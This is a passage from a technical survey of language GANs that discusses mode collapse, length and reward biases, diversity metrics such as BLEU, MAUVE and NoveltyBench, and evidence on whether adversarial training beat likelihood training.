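Retraining the discriminator lowers the score of whatever output the generator overproduces, but the generator may then overproduce a different one. Suppose real text consists of A and B in equal parts and the generator writes A 90% of the time. The optimal discriminator scores A at 0.36 and B at 0.83. A small step towards B would bring the generator closer to real text, but a large one might take it to 90% B, where the retrained discriminator would score A at 0.83 and B at 0.36.

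In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues compared this cycle to rock-paper-scissors and reproduced it with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. Their standard GAN never covered more than one cluster at a time, so it looked collapsed at any given moment, but it moved from cluster to cluster over the run.

The original game assumes that the generator moves first and the discriminator responds, so the generator does best by matching the data. In alternating training, the generator instead responds to the current discriminator, and does best by putting all its output on a single point. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests this reversed order as a cause of collapse, and notes that collapse doesn't seem to depend on any particular cost function. That counts against Shi and colleagues' claim that the reverse-KL component of the Jensen–Shannon divergence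 is a partial cause. The tutorial also reports that partial collapse is common in image GANs but complete collapse is rare.

Before each generator update, Metz and colleagues simulated several discriminator updates and differentiated through them, so the generator's gradient included the penalty that would follow if it concentrated on one point. With ten simulated updates, the generator covered all eight clusters. On images with 1,000 possible combinations of three digits, the method raised the number of combinations the generator produced from 31 to 327 when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and from 628 to 817 when it was half. Doubling the discriminator's size increased the number more than simulating its updates did, which fits the earlier evidence that a weak discriminator is easier to exploit.

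*Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) achieves a similar effect with less computation by penalizing the size of the discriminator's gradient, which is large when the discriminator can easily counter the generator. Both methods differentiate through the generated samples, so neither can be applied directly to text.

### Why short text scores well

A short text contains less evidence of its origin. In the example with bits, a typical generated string of 1,600 bits has a logit of −8 and a score of 0.0003, while a typical one of 100 bits has a logit of −0.5 and a score of 0.38. The generator can therefore raise its score about a thousandfold by switching to short strings, without correcting any bits.

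If all real strings were long, this would fail at once, because shortness would identify every fake. But dialogue and reviews come in many lengths. Suppose half the real strings have 100 bits and half have 1,600, the reward is the logit, and the discriminator is perfect and always up to date. The generator stops shifting towards short strings only when both lengths earn the same reward:

$$-0.5 + \log\frac{0.5}{s} = -8 + \log\frac{0.5}{1-s}$$

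where $s$ is the share of short strings. The solution has the generator writing a long string about once in 1,800 attempts. There is no chase here, and retraining doesn't help. Unless the generator can fix the small error in its bits, avoiding long strings is the best it can do under this reward.

### Rewards that add up

Length can also matter for a reason unrelated to detection. If the discriminator rewards every token and the generator maximises the total, adding a constant $c$ to each reward adds $cT$ to the total for a text of $T$ tokens. The constant would make no difference if the discriminator gave each text a single score.

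*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this bias in simulated robots that learn from a discriminator's score at every step. Two common rewards are $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive, and $\log D$, which is always negative. If $D = 0.5$ at every step, each additional step adds 0.69 to the total reward under the first and subtracts 0.69 under the second.

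In the smallest example, the expert walks from a start to a midpoint and then to the goal. An agent trained with the positive reward can earn more by walking to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. An optimal discriminator gives the step back a reward of zero, since the expert never takes it, but the agent collects the first leg's reward of 0.69 twice. With a standard discount of 1% per step, the detour earns 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the direct route.

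The size of the effect surprised the researchers. On a task where a one-legged robot has to keep hopping, they replaced the discriminator with a constant score of 0.5. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than one trained by plain imitation, because a positive reward for each step happened to suit the task. The same positive reward failed completely on a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, even with 600 demonstrations.

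The logit can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator recognises nearly all of the agent's behaviour as fake, so the rewards are mostly negative and agents end their episodes early. A text generator with a logit reward per token would have the same incentive to stop writing, and the incentive would grow as the discriminator became more dominant. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the problem for agents by adding a "finished" state and learning its reward like any other state's, so that stopping was rewarded only when the expert would have stopped. With this change, the arm learned the task quickly.

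### Replies that fit anywhere

In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) wanted to get rid of the dull replies that likelihood-trained systems gave, such as "I don't know" in answer to "what's your name". They trained a system on film subtitles to reply to the two preceding lines of dialogue. The discriminator read those lines together with the reply.

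An adversarial reward doesn't automatically discourage generic replies. Suppose a specific reply scores 0.8 when it fits the conversation and 0.05 when it doesn't, and a quarter of the generator's specific replies fit. Specific replies then average about 0.24. If "I don't know" scores 0.4 after almost any prompt, the generator gets a higher average reward by using it.

Retraining the discriminator lowers that 0.4, but perhaps not by enough to prevent overuse. An optimal discriminator gives a score of $1/(1+k)$ to a reply that the generator uses $k$ times as often as people do. If everything else the generator writes scores about 0.05, "I don't know" remains its best option until it uses the phrase about 19 times as often as people do. Discriminator dominance therefore makes overuse more rewarding, because the generator's other replies score almost nothing.

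Besides using a discriminator, Li and colleagues dropped training replies of fewer than five words, gave replies with rarer words a higher learning rate, and penalised words already used in a reply to prevent output such as "no. no. no." They applied the same measures to their baselines. They also had to alternate adversarial training with likelihood training, because otherwise the generator broke down within hours.

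Human judges preferred the adversarial system's reply in 62% of cases and the alternative's in 18%, a good result for the time. The alternative was already designed to avoid generic replies such as "I don't know", by favouring replies from which one could guess the preceding line. Even so, a separately trained classifier recognised 90% of the adversarial system's replies as machine-written. The study didn't measure variety across replies, and some of its examples are still evasive. Asked how long an illness had lasted, a version with one reward per reply answered that it didn't know, while a version with a reward for every word answered "A few months, I guess."

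### Loops without a discriminator

Language models trained without a discriminator also produce repetitive text, so repetition alone doesn't prove adversarial collapse. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that likelihood-trained models produce bland or looping text when the decoding method searches for the most probable continuation. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) explains that the loops sustain themselves because each repetition of a sentence raises the probability the model assigns to repeating it again. Random sampling gives the model a chance to leave the loop at every token.

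Such loops still occur in much larger models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition maths problems to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted an answer as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Another small model looped in 30%, while its teacher, the larger model whose answers it had been trained to imitate, looped in 4%. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops, though the small models' answers remained longer than their teacher's.

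One explanation for repetitive text also accounts for dull dialogue. Suppose 70% of the training examples continue with the correct next step and 30% restate an earlier fact. If the model can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones, likelihood training leads it to give each of the five a probability of 14%. The restatement keeps its 30% and is now the most probable option, so greedy decoding picks it every time. Similarly, "I don't know" can be the most probable reply even with a small share of the probability, when hundreds of specific replies divide up the rest.

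In both cases the model's probabilities still contain the variety, and sampling at temperature 1 brings it back, as it did for Caccia and colleagues' news model. Adversarial training changes the probabilities themselves, and Caccia and colleagues saw entropy fall as soon as it began. A collapsed generator therefore produces a narrow range of text even at temperature 1.

Raising the temperature *during* adversarial training doesn't prevent this. Guo and colleagues had suggested it as a way to get more varied text, but Caccia and colleagues pointed out that the generator can cancel the effect by learning more extreme raw scores. Its output is then less varied than before when the temperature is set back to 1. They trained 30 GANs that differed only in training temperature, and the results matched this prediction.

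### A reward for novelty

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, changed what the discriminator measures. They had found that an ordinary classifier recognised 98% of restaurant reviews and over 99% of food reviews correctly, so "Love it!" and a sentence about a delicious brisket both earned almost nothing. Their system, DP-GAN, uses a language model as its discriminator, and the reward for each word is

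$$R(y_k) = -\log D(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

where $D$ is now the probability that this language model gives the word. The discriminator learns to give generated text high probability and real text low probability, the opposite of what a language model normally learns. Phrases that the generator overuses become predictable and earn little, while rarer ones earn more, and the reward has no upper limit at which it could go flat.

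The table gives results for film dialogue. In the last column, judges ranked the outputs of four systems, and lower is better.

| Method | Words written | Distinct words | Distinct two-word phrases | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 81,100 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1.87 |
| SeqGAN | 83,400 | 1,400 | 4,500 | 1.64 |
| DP-GAN, word rewards only | 79,400 | 1,900 | 7,700 | not ranked |
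| DP-GAN, full | 97,300 | 2,100 | 10,800 | 1.55 |

Longer texts contain more distinct phrases, so raw counts can mislead. The version with word rewards only gives the fairest comparison. It wrote slightly less than the likelihood-trained model but used 75% more distinct two-word phrases. On restaurant reviews, the full system wrote 2.7 times as many words as the likelihood-trained model, so its counts are hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues attributed the extra length to the novelty of longer text. The reward may also have encouraged length because every word adds a positive amount, but dialogue replies didn't get longer with word rewards alone.

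A reward for unpredictability could also favour nonsense. Random words resemble neither the real nor the generated text that the discriminator has seen, so it isn't trained to score them low. DP-GAN also trains its generator on real text throughout, which probably keeps the output readable. Judges ranked DP-GAN slightly below SeqGAN for fluency on all three datasets.

### Entropy in the objective

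Shi and colleagues built the entropy bonus into the method. They assumed that real texts occur with probability proportional to $\exp(R(x))$ for some unknown reward $R$, which they learned as a sum of rewards for single words. The learning step raises the reward of real texts and lowers that of generated ones, and the generator then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x)] + H(p_{\text{gen}})$$

This is the earlier formula with $\tau = 1$, so the generator's best response to a fixed reward is to spread probability over different texts instead of putting it all on one. In the earlier example, where rewards lay between 0 and 1, a weight of 1 made the three texts almost equally likely. The rewards here aren't limited to that range, so the learned gaps between them can be as wide as the data require.

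The method was tested on image captions. Forward BLEU measures how much of the phrasing in generated captions also appears in real ones. Backward BLEU measures the reverse, so it falls if the generator leaves out phrasing found in real captions. Both use sequences of up to five words. The last column gives the share of judgements in which people thought a caption was real.

| Method | Forward BLEU | Backward BLEU | Taken for real |
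|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.434 | 0.508 | 20.5% |
| SeqGAN | 0.439 | 0.469 | 45.0% |
| LeakGAN | 0.632 | 0.506 | 54.3% |
| Shi and colleagues | 0.542 | 0.609 | 55.0% |
| Real captions | 0.557 | 0.601 | 72.5% |

LeakGAN's forward score is higher than that of real captions, which suggests that it kept to common phrases. Shi and colleagues' system scored close to real captions on both measures, and people judged its captions to be real about as often as LeakGAN's. On film reviews, which have longer sentences, its lead over LeakGAN was larger (46% against 39% judged real), though judges saw only 20 sentences from each system.

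Shi and colleagues credited the entropy term for the variety of the generated text, but they never trained the system without it, and the separate reward for each word could also have helped. Their explanation of why the method resists collapse is weaker than their results. The objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from the generator to the learned distribution, which gives only a small penalty when the generator leaves out part of that distribution. This is true whether or not the distribution has zeros, so their argument that it is never exactly zero does not show that the method is safe. The entropy term protects variety only to the extent that the generator can represent the learned distribution.

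Their result on SeqGAN's synthetic test is even less conclusive. They reported a plausibility score of 6.91 (lower is better), the best of any language GAN at the time. Caccia and colleagues got 5.50 from an ordinary likelihood-trained model by lowering its softmax temperature to 0.4. They got 4.58 by lowering it almost to zero, although the model then wrote the same sequence every time.

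## How is mode collapse measured, and did language GANs beat likelihood training?

A language GAN can score well on quality by repeating one plausible sequence, so researchers can't tell from a quality score alone whether the model writes better or has only narrowed its output. They also needed to measure variety and find a fair way to weigh it against quality.

### Scores that reward repetition

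SeqGAN's synthetic test measures plausibility by oracle loss, the average negative log-probability that an oracle network assigns to generated sequences. The same oracle generates the test's "real" sequences. Caccia and colleagues compared the GANs' published scores with those of their own likelihood-trained model at three softmax temperatures.

| Model | Oracle loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
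| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Shi and colleagues' system | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The likelihood-trained model came last at temperature 1 but beat every GAN at temperature 0.4. A perfect copy of the oracle would have an average loss equal to the oracle's entropy, so a generator with a lower loss must be overusing the oracle's most probable sequences.

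Real text has no oracle, so Yu and colleagues scored SeqGAN's samples with BLEU. BLEU-5 combines the shares of one-word to five-word sequences in the generated text that also occur in a reference corpus. A generator that repeats one sentence from the corpus 10,000 times therefore gets a perfect score.

BLEU can also be high for bad text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on news. This kind of model picks each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text, and ignores anything earlier. The model's samples were very poor, yet it scored 20.67 out of 100 on BLEU-5, while real text scored 20.73. The score was high because the model builds its text from short sequences in the training data, and BLEU-5 only compares sequences of up to five words.

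Caccia and colleagues found a similar problem with a neural model. At a temperature of about 0.95, its BLEU score was closest to that of real text, but the sentences made little sense. To get consistently good samples, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice as high as for real text.

### Measures of variety

Self-BLEU scores each generated sentence against the other generated sentences, so a high value means they share many phrases. It detects a generator that repeats one sentence, but the 5-gram model also passes this test, with a Self-BLEU-5 of 19.73, slightly lower, and so better, than the 20.73 of real text.

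Self-BLEU can also miss collapse at the level of topics. In *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018) imitated mode collapse by comparing real sentences from only some of a collection's topics with sentences from all its topics. Neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the missing topics, probably because many short word sequences appear in every topic.

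Held-out likelihood is the probability that the generator gives to real text outside its training data. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, where lower is better. It detects collapse well, because a generator that almost never writes film reviews gives real ones a tiny probability, but bad samples barely change it. Suppose a model with a perplexity of 42 starts writing random words in half its texts and is otherwise unchanged. The probability of each real text halves, which adds 0.69 to the total loss for that text. In a 50-token text, that is 0.014 per token, which raises the perplexity only to 42.6.

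Two other measures use a separate language model. The language-model score is the perplexity of generated samples under a model trained on real text. It reflects only quality, so a generator that repeats a few likely sentences scores very well. The reverse language-model score is the perplexity of real text under a new model trained on the generated samples. In Semeniuta and colleagues' tests, the reverse score got worse when they removed topics, dropped words or swapped words. It took too much computation to use while tuning a generator, because every measurement requires training another model.

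### Comparing whole collections of text

The Fréchet distance is cheaper. A pretrained network turns every sentence into a vector of features, and the distance compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the real and generated vectors:

$$\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature is 0 for half the real sentences and 2 for the rest, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. A collapsed generator whose sentences all have the value 1 matches the mean but has no spread, so its distance is 1. A generator whose values follow a bell curve with the right mean and standard deviation has a distance of zero, even though its most common values are near 1, which never occur in real text.

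In Semeniuta and colleagues' tests, the Fréchet distance rose sharply when topics were missing, but it was less sensitive than BLEU to swapped words. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues, who called their version the Fréchet embedding distance, found it could be sensitive to sentence length, so they made sure all the models they compared produced sentences of realistic lengths.

A generator that memorised its training sentences and repeated them at random would do almost perfectly on BLEU, the Fréchet distance and both language-model scores. Held-out likelihood or a search for copied passages would expose it. Such a search found that ScratchGAN, a system by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, shared fewer long word sequences with its training text than a likelihood-trained model did.

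Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, combined two kinds of error in one score: writing text that people wouldn't write, and failing to write text that they would. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text, $Q$ that of generated text, and $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ a blend of the two. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the points

$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

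trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. The constant $c$, normally 5, only spreads out the values. Nobody can compute these divergences over all possible texts, so MAUVE sorts the texts into about 500 clusters according to a language model's features and compares how often each source falls into each cluster.

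A low MAUVE score doesn't show whether a generator has collapsed or writes badly. Suppose human text falls equally into two clusters and a collapsed generator covers only one. Its score is about 0.28. Another generator gets exactly the same score if all human text belongs to one cluster and half the generator's output falls into a second cluster of nonsense. *Beyond One Output* (2026) similarly criticizes single diversity scores for newer models because they don't show how the outputs repeat.

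For web text generated by GPT-2, MAUVE was 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling, which matches earlier findings about the quality of these methods. Its ranking of eight GPT-2 settings correlated at 0.95 with human judgements of how human-like the text was, compared with 0.60 for Self-BLEU. The Fréchet distance wrongly improved as GPT-2's texts got longer and began to wander.

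*On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) found that MAUVE's success came from its clusters rather than its new curve. Older divergences worked at least as well when computed on the same clusters. Shuffling the sentences of a text often moved it to another cluster, but deleting every "a" and "the" had little effect. A generator could therefore score well with text that readers would find broken. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) confirmed that the score is useful only with informative features.

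### Newer tests for chat models

Chat models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so newer tests measure whether repeated answers to the same prompt contain different ideas. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts with many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle". They counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained on their judgements sorts ten answers to a prompt into groups, and the number of groups is the diversity score.

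A second score also includes quality. It assumes that after each answer a user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers count for less:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,i-1}}$$

where $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.24, while ten different perfect answers score 10.

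| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Llama 3.2 1B had the most varied answers but low utility, because many of them were poor. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that diversity alone misleads in such cases. The counts are approximate, since the classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models.

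The test in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) lacks such a comparison. It samples 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from many models and measures the cosine similarity between the answers' feature vectors. A model's average similarity on a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports that more capable models tend to give less varied answers on this test (correlation −0.59).

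Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble one another. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this resemblance doesn't explain all of the repetition, but without human answers for comparison, we can't tell how much is unusual. The repetition is easier to see by reading the answers. When 15 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared time to a river.

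Diversity scores based on word counts can rise even as a model's outputs become more alike in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared a base model with versions its developers had tuned to answer questions. On story prompts, one tuned version's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Self-BLEU also measures only wording, so it could easily miss such a loss of variety in meaning.

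A drop in diversity can be harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers by measuring diversity in correct answers alone. This left 83% of the drop in diversity on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of simple programming problems.

### Tuning every model in the same way

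Most early GAN papers reported the best single run. Semeniuta and colleagues instead searched for each model's best settings over 100 trials, judged by Fréchet distance, and then trained it seven more times with those settings. They used 600,000 short sentences, mostly descriptions of everyday scenes, and almost all the generators were small recurrent networks of the same type. The table shows the averages for some of the models. Higher is better for BLEU-4 and the human ratings, which run from 1 to 5, and lower is better for the other measures.

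| Model | BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Language-model score | Reverse score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.204 | 0.273 | 28.7 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.316 | 27.1 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
| SeqGAN, reward for every token | 0.192 | 0.364 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 3.27 |
| SeqGAN, rollouts | 0.213 | 0.348 | 61.7 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| LeakGAN variant | 0.210 | 0.352 | 35.9 | 99.5 | 3.22 |
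| Wasserstein GAN, recurrent | 0.197 | 1.464 | 221 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

BLEU can reveal little about the quality of generated text. The Wasserstein GAN scored close to the likelihood-trained model but wrote sentences such as "a young woman is sitting on a into into". Unlike the other GANs in the table, it had no likelihood pretraining, so comparing it with them doesn't isolate the effect of the type of critic.

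SeqGAN with one reward per sentence came closest to beating likelihood training. Its language-model score and human rating were slightly better, but the difference in human ratings was well within the variation between runs, and its reverse score was clearly worse. Lowering the likelihood-trained model's temperature might have changed its scores in the same way, but Semeniuta and colleagues didn't test that.

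"On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation" concludes that tuned language models did better than any of the GANs. Its table supports a weaker claim, also made in the paper, that no GAN was convincingly better. The hyperparameter search provides stronger evidence, because the Fréchet distance was best when the generator's learning rate during adversarial training was the lowest tried, which amounts to hardly any adversarial training.

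### The temperature sweep

If a GAN writes better but less varied sentences than a likelihood-trained model, a single quality score and a single variety score for each can't show which model is better. Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety, which produced a curve for each model. If a GAN's result lies on the worse side of the likelihood curve, the likelihood-trained model can match the GAN's variety with better quality at some temperature.

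They also tried to give adversarial training a good chance. Their system, RL-GAN, could combine ideas from several papers, including rewards for every token, LeakGAN's shared features, an entropy bonus and alternating rounds of likelihood training. For each dataset, they ran 300 trials with different combinations and settings. The likelihood-trained model used the same code with adversarial training switched off and got only a sixth as many trials.

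In the synthetic test, variety was measured by the loss on held-out sequences from the oracle. RL-GAN did better than the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, but the likelihood-trained model beat all three at every level of variety. Cooperative Training (CoT), a related method that doesn't use policy gradients, only matched the likelihood-trained model.

The table compares the earlier GANs' published scores on news and image captions with those of a likelihood-trained model. Higher BLEU-5 and lower Self-BLEU-5 are better. The likelihood-trained model's news scores are for a temperature of 0.8.

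| Text | News, BLEU-5 | News, Self-BLEU-5 | Captions, BLEU-5 | Captions, Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

On captions, likelihood training matched or beat every GAN on both measures. On news, at this single setting, it beat LeakGAN and TextGAN on both but produced less varied text than SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN. Over the rest of the curve, it beat those three as well. It also beat RL-GAN on news when Caccia and colleagues measured quality with the language-model score and variety with the reverse language-model score.

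They also recorded what happened when a generator switched from likelihood training to adversarial training. Its loss on held-out text jumped at once, which they interpreted as a sharp drop in entropy. A higher loss shows directly only that real text has become less probable under the model, which can also happen when the model gets worse. But a drop in entropy fits the rest of the evidence, since the GANs' samples could look better while their variety shrank. The best versions of RL-GAN had long pretraining and the smallest learning rates, much like the best models in Semeniuta and colleagues' search.

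### Objections to the verdict

There is strong evidence that none of the small language GANs of 2016 to 2018 balanced quality and variety better than likelihood training. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (2022) gave much the same assessment of the field. However, the comparisons had several weaknesses.

The older GANs' news results were single published points, not full temperature curves. They show that likelihood training beat each GAN as its developers had run it, though some of the GANs might have come closer at another temperature. RL-GAN was tested across a full range of temperatures and still did worse than likelihood training.

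Temperature is also imperfect because it acts on one word at a time. Suppose half of a model's texts are identical and begin with A, while the other half begin with B and continue in 100 equally likely ways. Lowering the temperature of whole texts to 0.5 would give the text beginning with A 99% of the probability. Lowering it word by word leaves A and B at 50% each. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proves that word-by-word temperature sometimes can't reproduce the effect of temperature on whole texts. Caccia and colleagues therefore also tried beam search, which keeps the most probable of several partial sentences, and a method that rejects improbable samples, but likelihood training still beat RL-GAN.

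De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspected that language-model scores favour likelihood-trained models because the scoring model was trained the same way. This could explain part of the gap on those scores, but BLEU and Self-BLEU, which use no language model, gave the same ranking. Their own results depended more on the measure. ScratchGAN, which used no likelihood training, had a slightly better Fréchet distance than a likelihood-trained model across a temperature sweep. They selected their best models by Fréchet distance, however, which may have helped ScratchGAN on that measure. The likelihood-trained model appeared more varied on the language-model scores, and its perplexity on news was 42, compared with 154 for ScratchGAN. These results are more mixed than Caccia and colleagues suggest when they cite the study as further proof that likelihood training wins.

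The data and networks were also small. The news dataset has about 300,000 sentences of at most 50 tokens and a vocabulary of under 6,000 words. *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023) still used it, along with image captions and the synthetic test. Nearly all the generators were recurrent networks that wrote isolated sentences without a prompt, so the conclusion may not hold for large pretrained models that answer questions.

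Two later papers that claimed GANs beat likelihood training used a temperature sweep, and both started from pretrained networks. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) found a clear improvement over likelihood training on captions but no significant difference on news. *ColdGANs* (Scialom and colleagues) used Caccia and colleagues' curves and reported that its GANs compared favourably with likelihood training.

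The GPT-4o ratings of Generative Adversarial Distillation can't show whether newer models avoid mode collapse, because they cover only one answer per prompt from each student. A student that gave nearly the same good answer on every attempt would not get a lower rating.

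## What does likelihood training contribute as a starting point and an anchor?

Nearly every language GAN that performed almost as well as likelihood training had started from a likelihood-trained generator. Developers have used likelihood training to pretrain the generator, to update it further during the adversarial stage, and to produce a fixed reference model that the generator is penalized for diverging from.

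### A starting point

A policy gradient can only reinforce text that the generator samples, and an untrained generator choosing among thousands of words almost never samples a sentence. Semeniuta and colleagues wrote that language GANs barely beat random output without pretraining.

In both of the large hyperparameter searches in the previous section, the best GANs had the smallest learning rates, and Caccia and colleagues concluded that such GANs stay close to the likelihood solution they reach in pretraining. Adversarial training may have had little to add, or, as de Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspected, pretraining may have confined the generators to a region with no better solution. They built ScratchGAN to find out what happens without pretraining.

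### ScratchGAN

ScratchGAN gives each word $t$ its own reward, $r_t = 2D - 1$, and the generator also gets credit for later rewards, at a discount:

$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s$$

On news, the best discount factor $\gamma$ was 0.23, so a reward three words later counted for about 1% of its full value. Each word's update therefore depended almost entirely on how real the sentence looked at that point and one or two words later.

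Large batches and a regularised discriminator also mattered. The large batches (512 sentences for news) averaged out noise in the policy gradient. A batch eight times larger cuts the noise by a factor of about 2.8. The discriminator had dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues thought these measures kept it from memorising the training data.

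"Training Language GANs from Scratch" measured what each part contributed by starting from a model similar to SeqGAN but without pretraining, then adding large batches, regularisation, pretrained word vectors and a baseline in turn. The Fréchet distance on news fell from 0.084 to 0.015. Large batches brought the biggest improvement, though the size of each improvement depends on the order in which the parts were added. Training was also stable, and none of 50 runs with different random seeds diverged or collapsed.

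Much of what they tried failed, including a Wasserstein loss, five discriminator updates per generator update, and starting with a simple discriminator and switching to a more complex one. Training against past versions of the networks didn't improve results either. In the best news model, the discriminator's learning rate was about 100 times the generator's, whereas in Orsini and colleagues' work on robots, unregularised discriminators needed a much lower learning rate than the agent.

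ScratchGAN's text was still poor. One sample includes the words "our families are coming from a friend of a family", although the likelihood-trained model's samples made little more sense. On news, ScratchGAN's perplexity of 154 was far better than the 5,725 of random output but worse than the 42 of likelihood training. The gap between 154 and 42 is a difference of 1.3 in loss per word, which makes a real 20-word sentence about 200 billion times less probable under ScratchGAN than under the likelihood-trained model. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues attributed the gap to a lack of variety and weak grammar. Any generator that matched real text would have a low perplexity, however it was trained, although they pointed out that the measure favours a model trained to minimise it.

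So a language GAN can train stably without likelihood pretraining, but the resulting model was not clearly better than one trained by likelihood. ScratchGAN also benefited from word vectors pretrained on a much larger body of text.

### InitialGAN

Ren and Li (2022) found in *InitialGAN* that ScratchGAN no longer beat likelihood training on news once they removed those word vectors. Their own system needs no outside text. A network called the aligner first assigns each word a small region in a vector space. The generator then outputs a vector at each step, and the aligner's last layer turns it into a word. A Wasserstein critic compares the generated vectors with those of real text, so the critic's gradient reaches the generator without a policy gradient.

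This design leaves no word probabilities to sample from, so the randomness has to come from elsewhere. Random numbers in the input tend to have little effect on generators that write word by word, so Ren and Li switched off a random 75% of the input at every step, in training and in use. Without this, the Self-BLEU of the captions rose from 39 to 72.

The table gives their scores out of 100. Backward BLEU, which they call Inverse BLEU, is the measure Shi and colleagues used, and a higher score is better.

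| Text | Captions, Self-BLEU | Captions, backward BLEU | News, Self-BLEU | News, backward BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 34.8 | 35.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Likelihood training | 37.2 | 32.0 | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| ScratchGAN | 35.7 | 30.8 | 19.0 | 17.2 |
| InitialGAN | 39.1 | 33.1 | 23.7 | 17.7 |

InitialGAN leads on backward BLEU by about a point, but its text is more repetitive. Ren and Li ruled out a temperature sweep because InitialGAN has no softmax temperature. They could still have varied the temperature of the likelihood-trained model. That model's news text was more varied than real news, so a slightly lower temperature might have closed the gap.

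Ren and Li describe InitialGAN as the first language GAN to beat likelihood training without any pretraining. It uses no pretraining on outside data and does not pretrain the generator, but its aligner first trains for up to 200 epochs on recovering hidden words, and the aligner's last layer stays fixed inside the generator. The adversarial stage then takes up to 3,000 epochs. It is slow because the generator must generate every training sentence word by word, while likelihood training can process all the words of a real sentence at once. Ren and Li considered this a serious obstacle to using large datasets. In *Representation modeling based language GANs*, Ren (2024) later used generators that produce all the words at the same time.

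### ColdGANs

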